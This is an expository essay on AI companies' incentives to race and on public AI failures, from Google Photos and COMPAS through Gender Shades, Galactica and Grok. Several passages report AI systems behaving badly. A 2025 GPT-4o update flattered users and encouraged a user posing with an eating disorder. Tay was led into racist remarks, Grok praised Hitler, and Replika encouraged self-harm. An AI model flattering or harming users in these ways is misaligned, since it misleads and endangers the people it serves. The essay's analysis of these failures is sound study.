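In the 2013 model, the race has a single winner and a definite end. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI at the time, doubt in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that AI must work like this. They point out that a company entering a market late can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and know which regulations it will face. Some business researchers think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true in AI, speed matters less and companies have less reason to give up safety for it.

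A race may also have no end. Companies would then compete to stay ahead year after year, as chipmakers do, and a company that loses one round can recover in the next. The pressure to trade safety for speed would continue, though, especially among closely matched companies. Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that endless races tend to turn into monopolies, and that a company far in front has less reason to make that trade. The formula *d*/*e* also implies that a large lead lets the leader be safe.

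### Customers, courts and trust

Drug companies also benefit from being first to market, but they do not generally compete by dropping their safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. AI companies face similar but weaker incentives. Their customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, and often the developers can't either. Many of the people at risk are not customers. For example, a court may buy software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the defendant suffers if it is biased. A company also cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, so it may give too little weight to the risk of a catastrophe.

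The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives much the same diagnosis seven years later. It warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence about how well these work in the long run.

Askell and colleagues describe the result as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful but each expects to gain by being careless. In an invented example, two companies earn 3 each if both are careful and 1 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. Each company therefore earns more by being careless, whatever the other does.

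Now suppose customers can tell whether a company is careful, and some leave a careless company when its rival is careful. The careless company then earns 2.5 instead of 4, and the careful one 0.5 instead of 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, a careful company can expect to earn 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) and a careless one 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*). Being careful is now better if *p* is above one half, so a company will be careful only if it trusts its rival to be careful too.

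This is why trust is one of the five factors that Askell and colleagues think make cooperation easier. The other four concern payoffs: how much companies gain if all are careful, how little a careful one loses if the others are not, how little a careless one gains, and how badly everyone does if nobody is careful. They cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. Such a promise helps only if rivals believe it. It may also be hard to tell whether a company is keeping its promise, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their simple model, in which companies either cooperate or defect, leaves this out.

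Some later models include the chance that a developer is caught being unsafe. In *To regulate or not*, a 2019 paper on the race for AI supremacy, safe developers pay an extra cost, while unsafe ones move faster but risk disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, a 2020 paper using a similar model, adds a chance that people discover a developer is unsafe and refuse its products. The faster developer then earns nothing, so the expected benefit of speed falls as exposure becomes more likely.

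Competition can also make companies more careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models several companies that rent a language model from one provider. In its example, the companies are travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. A safer chatbot saves an agency money and helps it take business from the others. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The provider may spend too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of a safer model.

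In this model, additional safety training never makes the product less useful, so companies do not face the trade-off central to the 2013 model. Tsoy also limits the analysis to smaller, frequent errors and excludes catastrophes. These assumptions probably fit much ordinary AI business. A bank has good reason to avoid a chatbot that insults its customers, but the developer cannot learn from the bank's complaints whether the next model could help someone make a weapon.

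### When companies can slow down later

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies that care only about their own profits can change their development speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies' top speed. If the more capable company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

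In the simplest comparison, two companies either race forever or both advance only as fast as safety does. Suppose their profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they keep to the pace of safety. Racing then adds 5 percentage points of growth a year, but it also carries a yearly risk of losing everything. If that risk is constant and greater than 5%, both companies do better by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's notation, the condition is λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β), where λ is the rate of disaster, *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of top speed, and α − β is the growth in profits when both race.

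Restraint that benefits both companies does not always last, because each might still gain by moving ahead alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low. At moderate risk, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. At high risk, only restraint is stable. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain but does not rule out racing, even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can move.

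This is more hopeful than the 2013 model, but it depends on companies judging the risk correctly. Two companies that believe a disaster is very unlikely will race even if they are wrong.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about secrecy from the 2013 model. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because one company can build a large lead before the other responds. Teams in the 2013 model use information only to judge how close the race is, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model they can also use it to check that nobody has broken an informal agreement. Openness is therefore likely to help most when there is some restraint to protect, and it may do harm when bitter rivals make a single, final choice.

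Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan estimates that three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A binding common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4%. Each company races because it would gain from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it adds. If one slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit is lost.

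These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that racing companies use half their computing power for research. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies are racing this hard. Gan's result about acting alone does not depend on the exact percentages, and it fits many developers' complaint that they can't risk slowing down by themselves.

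Gan also finds that the race would stop if every company published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead. But big companies seem to have become less willing to share truly new research. That was the impression of a regular attendee of the NeurIPS conference, according to Mint's report from the December 2025 meeting, which quotes no company on the point.

### How talk of a race can start one

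In all these models, companies respond to what they believe about each other, and those beliefs can be wrong. With enmity of 1, a leader whose true lead is 0.3 will cut its safety level from 0.3 to 0.1 if newspapers and officials convince it that its lead is only 0.1. The chance of disaster then rises from 70% to 90%, even though the rival is no faster than before. Hostile talk can have a similar effect by raising enmity.

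Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the risks of talking about an AI race as well as those of an actual race. Their main concerns were that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that countries would be more likely to come into conflict. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of skilled researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they asked what researchers could do about the risks, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

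Researchers had already tried to discourage racing. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) discusses a principle that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. The principle carried no penalties, and a company could sincerely support it while waiting for others to act on it first.

The atomic bomb is the usual example of a race based partly on a mistake. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged a delay for more calculations. American officials pressed on partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

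Hostility can also make the side that is behind take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. The country that is behind waits until it has caught up if the two are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. If it is close behind and the rivalry is bitter, it is more likely to risk using the technology before it is safe. A government that emphasises both the threat and the closeness of the contest could therefore encourage the recklessness it fears, although nobody has measured how large this effect is in AI.

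### What companies did after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft and Google both announced competing chatbots within ten weeks. Mint reports that a new version of Google's Gemini model rose up the leaderboards just before NeurIPS 2025, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. These events show that developers watch each other closely and react fast, but not that anyone skipped a safety test, because a company can also speed up by moving staff from other products.

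The evidence about safety tests comes largely from anonymous sources. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests of its GPT-4o model for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. The Post relied on three people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. One said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and an insider said "we basically failed at the process".

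OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features at first so that safety work could continue, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*. But an unnamed member of the testing team admitted that the timing had been squeezed and said that the company was rethinking its approach.

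In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess new models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* contrasts this with the six months allowed for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" in that title came from an unnamed tester. Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework, which also allowed it to loosen some safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without them.

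The two newspaper reports are about a year apart and describe the same kind of pressure, so one disgruntled employee is unlikely to explain both. Testing time is an imperfect measure of caution, because automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, and a small update may need less testing than a new model. But the testers themselves called the change reckless, which they probably would not have done if better tools explained most of it. Both reports concern OpenAI, so they provide little evidence about whether other developers behaved better or just had staff who were less willing to speak out.

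The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks and safeguards, states that more than 100 outside testers worked on versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI launched the model in May, so outside testing continued for weeks after the public could use it, and the company published the finished report after that testing ended. This was partly sensible, because OpenAI was releasing features in stages and testers can learn from a product in use. But customers, and outside researchers who might have objected to the release, could not read the full results before the launch.

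### The argument from China

Companies have been much more open about citing competition with China as a reason to avoid restrictions. Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument back to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models before release, warned on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 submission on the US government's AI plan, including in support of looser copyright rules for training data.

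Companies made this argument publicly, but it is harder to tell whether they believed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk from AI. Such fears are not absurd, and Transformer accepts that some people who express them are sincere. But companies have used the same race to justify opposite policies. Amodei wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

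Transformer also questions whether China's government is in the race that American officials describe. China's main national AI plan is about using AI throughout the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence. A five-year plan from March 2026 mentions it cautiously, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power for one big project. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build artificial general intelligence, and companies could race to do so without a government plan. The article draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been warning about race talk since 2018, so it is not independent support for his earlier view.

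Some critics argue that racing would be a mistake even if the fears about China were justified. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the belief that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that governments that believe this have good reason to fear a rival that is about to succeed, so the race makes war more likely. They add that it would also raise the risk of losing control of the AI and endanger liberal democracy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a two-country model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In the model, a country that races gains speed but accepts less safety, which isn't worthwhile if finishing second would do it little harm.

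Rivals might also make a deal. *The IAEA Solution*, a paper on sharing knowledge to prevent technology races, describes a pact in which the leading country shares some discoveries and the other agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Both would keep to it out of self-interest, but they would need to talk to each other first. In 2025, the US government published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

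## How public failures changed what researchers tested

Leaderboards gave researchers little reason to look for harm, and competition gave companies a reason to rush ahead without checking for it, so outsiders did much of the looking. In several well-known cases, someone who had no part in building a system noticed it doing something offensive or unfair and complained publicly, and researchers eventually developed a new test in response.

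A failure has to go through four steps before it changes a field's norms, and many don't complete all four. First, someone must notice the failure, which is hard when every user gets a different result. Second, someone must trace it to a particular system and the people who made it. Third, researchers must develop a repeatable test that measures how often it occurs. Finally, reviewers, customers or regulators must come to expect that test in later work and think less of a paper or product that omits it.

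### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google's Photos app, released in May 2015, sorted people's pictures by what was in them. Within a few months, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. He asked Google on Twitter what sample images it had used. The company was "appalled and genuinely sorry", according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google then stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla.

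Eight years later, The New York Times tested the app on 44 images for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app couldn't find these primates either, though both apps could recognise lemurs. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training images had included too few Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release.

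A Google spokesman said the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team, also supported removing the gorilla label, at least for a while, because few people need it and applying it wrongly is a serious insult. The decision was reasonable for a product, but it left outsiders unable to tell whether the underlying software had improved, since a blocked label produces no errors to count.

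Google may have learned more from the episode than it made public. An anonymous source who worked at the company told The New York Times that a Nest security camera later mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that Google fixed the fault before customers had the product. If this single account is accurate, Google's own tests had improved, but other developers still had no test to copy.

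### Tay and deliberate abuse

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in March 2016, learned from the people who talked to it. Some of them worked together to feed it racist remarks, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, apologised and said the team had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack.

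Other researchers could turn what Tay's attackers did into a procedure. In 2019 Emily Dinan and colleagues at Facebook paid people to write offensive messages that an automatic filter would miss, retrained the filter on those messages, and asked people to try again. Developers now do something similar on a larger scale, called red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Tay was only one reason for this. Red teaming came from the armed forces and computer security, and companies would probably have needed it for chatbots anyway.

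### COMPAS and two definitions of fairness

COMPAS is a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. The program had given medium or high risk scores to 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not.

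Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a score meant much the same for both races, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants rated as high risk went on to reoffend. Both sides had calculated correctly. Within months, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a program generally cannot be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates.

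A hypothetical example shows why. In each group, a program flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

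Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they are in group A. In general, the share of non-reoffenders flagged is *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*, where *p* is the group's reoffending rate, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders flagged. If two groups have the same *v* and *t* but different *p*, this share must differ between them unless the program never flags anyone wrongly. In real data *p* usually comes from arrests, so part of the difference between groups may reflect where police look for crime.

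ProPublica published its data and code, and the Broward County records became one of the most used datasets in research on fairness. Researchers could now publish better fairness scores on these records without knowing much about courts. The case produced several repeatable tests of fairness, but they were incompatible, and there was no agreement about which one a court should require. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges continue to consider COMPAS scores, with written warnings about the scores' limits.

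### How Gender Shades measured the problem

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a photographed face as male or female. They were sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose program was called Face++. Developers could rent the programs over the internet and build them into their own products. None of the documentation gave a program's accuracy on an existing benchmark for the task.

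Existing collections of faces were of little use for comparing groups. IJB-A, a US government benchmark meant to be geographically diverse, included only 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people. In another collection, Adience, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They picked these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations together covered both ends of the range of skin colour. Politicians are public figures, and governments post their portraits under permissive licences. The portraits are also easy to analyse because the light is steady and people face the camera, so a program that fails on them would probably do worse on ordinary snapshots.

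Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer, and counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They classified the portraits by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many skin tones. Because the programs offered only two gender labels, the study could not examine how they treated transgender people.

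| Error rate, spring 2017 | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's program got about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women wrong, and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of each program's mistakes. The Face++ row shows why it helped to look at sex and skin type together. Face++ had a 16.5% error rate for darker-skinned people overall, but almost all of those errors were on women, and it did best on darker-skinned men.

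The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so poor photographs might have caused the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using the South African members of parliament in their sample, 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned, who were photographed in much the same way. The three programs misclassified between 23.8% and 36.0% of the darker-skinned women in this group and none of the lighter-skinned women. The zero is not very precise, because there were only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but image quality does not explain the whole gap. Skin colour may not explain all of it either, because, as Buolamwini and Gebru point out, it may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting as a man or woman, that were rare in the training photographs.

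Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, so the study was not fully independent of one of the companies it tested. But others could check it because the paper describes the faces and procedure in enough detail to rebuild the benchmark.

### What the named companies did

The three companies received the paper in December 2017, with company names removed. In February 2018 the New York Times reported the results, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented them at a conference with the companies named. Computer security researchers report software flaws in a similar way. They tell the maker privately, allow time for repairs and then publish. Naming several competitors together added pressure, because each could expect the others to respond.

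*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 using the same portraits, which nobody had given to the companies. It also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

| | Named in Gender Shades | Error on darker women, 2017 | Error on darker women, 2018 | Error on everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
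| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Raji and Buolamwini's results are unusually good evidence that exposure changed what companies did, because they come from running the same test on the products before and after, not from the companies' promises. The improvement was largest for the group the audit had highlighted, while the error rate for lighter-skinned men, which was already tiny, fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Overall error also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 points, so the companies did not have to give up accuracy for fairness.

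### What the follow-up leaves unproved

Estimating the effect of being named would mean comparing how much the named and unnamed companies improved, but nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. They might have started at 50% and improved more than IBM did. They differed from the named companies in other ways too. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, so its results are a poor guide to how a company behaves when it has never heard of it.

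Five companies is also a very small sample. On darker-skinned women, IBM was 15.5 points worse than Microsoft, which the audit had also named, and only 5.5 points better than Kairos, which it had not, so any effect of being named varied a lot. IBM and Microsoft may already have been planning updates, although the speed of IBM's release and the pattern of the improvements make it unlikely that such plans explain all of the change.

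Companies could also have tuned their software to portraits like these without improving it on other faces. The results depended heavily on the test method. IBM's own version of the test reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, against the 16.97% that the follow-up found, because IBM counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident.

A company can also fix errors on one task without fixing them on a related one. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. A false match can lead the police to the wrong person, a danger Buolamwini and Gebru had warned about.

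Some attempts to make face datasets more varied caused new harm. IBM assembled a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to help train face recognition. The New York Times recounts that in 2019 contractors collecting face scans of darker-skinned people for Google reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing".

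The largest concession came in June 2020, during the protests against racism and police violence in the United States. IBM left the face-recognition business, Amazon paused police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until a federal law regulated its use. Civil rights groups had been citing Gender Shades in their campaigns, but the protests probably better explain the timing. Giving up sales is stronger evidence of a change than fixing a product, though outsiders cannot tell how much the companies expected to earn from police sales.

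The idea of separate error rates for different groups lasted among researchers. In 2019 Mitchell, Gebru, Raji and several colleagues proposed "model cards", short documents that accompany a model and report how well it works for each group. Outside audits also became popular, but Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini complain in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that these audits remain poorly defined. A company can therefore advertise an audit of its product without making clear what the auditor measured.

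### Tiny Images and PULSE

By 2020 critics were examining the datasets that researchers shared as well as the products that companies sold. One dataset, Tiny Images, contained nearly 80 million small pictures. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and New York University had gathered them by searching the web for tens of thousands of nouns from a dictionary-like database, without removing slurs from the list. Researchers used the dataset for over a decade before Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane pointed out in 2020 that thousands of pictures of people had racist or misogynist labels.

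The creators withdrew the collection that June and asked everyone to delete their copies. They said the pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels, were too small to check reliably by eye. But researchers kept using CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark drawn from Tiny Images. Prabhu and Birhane's method was easy to repeat, and in 2021 they and a colleague examined LAION-400M, a much larger set of web images and captions, and again found racist and pornographic material. Researchers had taken up the test faster than dataset creators had begun running it before publication.

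In the same month, users of PULSE, a program from Duke University that turns a blurred face into a sharp one, fed it a blurred picture of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed training photographs that showed mainly white people, and thought engineers building products needed to worry about this more than academic researchers did. Gebru objected that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased datasets, because people also choose what to build, whom to test it on and what to call a success.

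LeCun was right that the training data mattered, and the follow-up to Gender Shades is consistent with that, since IBM and Microsoft both stressed better data when explaining their improvements. But his division of labour between researchers and engineers is less convincing. Developers put published models into products, and a research group released PULSE directly to the public. The Duke team responded by adding a discussion of bias and a model card to the paper. By then, NeurIPS had decided to ask every author about the broader impact of their work.

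### Galactica and invented references

Meta put its language model Galactica online in November 2022 as a tool for summarising and writing about science. It had trained the model on some 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific texts. Visitors soon got it to write confident nonsense, including an encyclopedia-style article on the history of bears in space, and to attribute invented papers to real scientists. Meta took the public demonstration down after three days.

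The Galactica team had tested the model for stereotypes, toxic language and truthfulness, and the website warned visitors that language models can make things up. But these tests did not measure how often the model would mislead someone who used it as advertised.

Tests for invented facts are now common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, describes one with 6,000 questions that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise a model for declining to answer. Under an ordinary accuracy score, by contrast, a model loses nothing by guessing. Across 26 models, the rate of invented answers on the 6,000-question test ranged from 22% to 94%. The report also compared seven prominent models, mostly from 2025. Nearly all the developers reported the usual capability benchmarks, but most results for tests of bias, security, truthfulness and manipulation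 were missing. Developers often run such tests privately, so others cannot compare the results.

### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked the chatbot for encouragement, which it gave. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

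OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic model passed testing. In training, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and people tend to vote for answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial result is less surprising given that such trials also count thumbs-up votes. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it.

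Tests for sycophancy already existed before this failure. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a chatbot, but none of this work was part of its pre-release checks. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users, while this failure put ordinary users asking for advice at risk.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat deception, invented facts and personality problems as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression. Later in 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared the company's account to a good report on a service outage. Software engineers have long published such reports, and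 the comparison suggests that AI developers could do the same. It would be stronger evidence of a change in practice if OpenAI had since delayed a profitable release because a tester disliked the model's manner.

### Grok repeats Tay's failure

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into the social network X, made antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Stanford HAI reports that this happened shortly after an update relaxed Grok's safety filters. xAI removed the posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

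Tay had done much the same nine years earlier, but Microsoft could plausibly say that it had overlooked an attack. xAI had loosened the safeguards itself because it wanted a more provocative chatbot, so critics called the result predictable. By 2025 any developer could look up how to test for such behavior, but a repeatable test changes little when the developer considers failing it part of the product's appeal.

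Around the turn of 2026, users of X got Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. After an outcry and threats from regulators, xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers and then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. As with Google Photos, outsiders saw a new restriction but had no published test for checking the next version.

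### What the incident counts measure

In this field, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and which became known outside the team responsible. The AI Incident Database has collected incident reports since 2020 so that developers can look up what went wrong before. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. The gorilla labels are incident 16. The editors list Google's later refusal to label apes as a separate incident, number 587, based on The New York Times article.

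Stanford HAI gives the database's totals as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Every yearly total before 2022 was below 100. A second monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to search news in many languages. It counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, a record at the time.

The count of incidents rose 55% between 2024 and 2025, but this does not show that AI became 55% more harmful, because the count also depends on how many harmful events people notice and report, and how many of those reports the database's editors accept. If the number of events and the share recorded each rose by a quarter, the count would rise by 56%. Use of AI was also growing fast, so the risk per use could have fallen while the count rose. The database relies heavily on English-language media and on cases that attract attention. Our World in Data's *Global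 annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the editors keep adding old incidents, so a recent year's figure may still change.

Surveys of organisations provide a partial check, because they do not depend on journalists. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. Among organisations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This fits a moderate rise in harm concentrated in a minority of organisations, but the organisations were reporting on themselves, and some may have become better at noticing incidents. Together the sources make it likely that the number of harmful events is growing, but they cannot show by how much, or whether AI is becoming safer per use.

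### Harms that nobody can trace

Alciné could take a screenshot of the insult, but many people harmed by AI never see comparable evidence. Amazon's engineers discovered that a program they had built to score job applications marked down women because it had learned from the company's past hiring. A woman rejected by such a program could not have found the pattern without seeing other applicants' results. Buolamwini and Gebru could test face analysis from outside because the companies sold access to it, but employers and banks do not usually let the public run many invented applications through their software.

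When AI is used for fraud, even the system's maker may be unknown. After the American retailer Joann filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, criminals set up convincing copies of its website. Stanford HAI cites security experts who say AI has made such copying much easier. A shopper who lost money to one of these sites could not tell which model, if any, had helped build it. Because no developer gets the blame, none has a particular reason to test whether its models can be used this way.

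Other harms build up too slowly for a test that looks at one answer at a time to detect. According to a summary by Stanford HAI, a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion chatbot, found verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm and users who went along with harmful behaviour because they had come to trust the program. Most safety frameworks do not cover harm that arises from a long relationship.

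Companies could make tracing easier by disclosing more about their models, but they disclosed less in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that the average score on an index of developers' transparency rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with large gaps in disclosure about training data and the models' effects after release.

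## How conferences came to ask authors about harm

People discovered most of the failures described so far only after a product or dataset was in use. In a March 2018 blog post, twelve computer scientists proposed checking for harm earlier, when researchers submit a paper. The twelve belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger members of the Association for Computing Machinery, and later reissued the post as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They argued that peer reviewers should require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative".

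Hecht and colleagues thought computer scientists regularly promised benefits to society and left out the drawbacks, as if medical researchers reported how well a treatment worked but never its side effects. Under their plan, a researcher who automated part of a common job would also have to discuss the people who held that job. A researcher who built a device that let disabled people manage without a helper would have to mention the helper's lost work and the user's lost company.

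Nobody can list every possible effect, so they suggested starting with any relevant harm that had already received significant press coverage. Authors whose work seemed likely to do more harm than good would describe new technology or laws that might change that. If the harm still seemed likely to outweigh the good, they thought reviewers of grant applications should be very critical, because taxpayers should not have to fund research that hurts them. They said conferences should still publish such papers, but universities should consider a researcher's choice of projects in hiring and promotion, as universities already do with plagiarism.

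In *The ethics of computer science*, Gibney (2018) interviewed Brent Hecht for *Nature* about a proposal that Gibney called controversial. Authors who failed to disclose possible harm would risk rejection. Hecht warned that computer science might otherwise be grouped with the oil and tobacco industries.

### The compulsory statement of 2020

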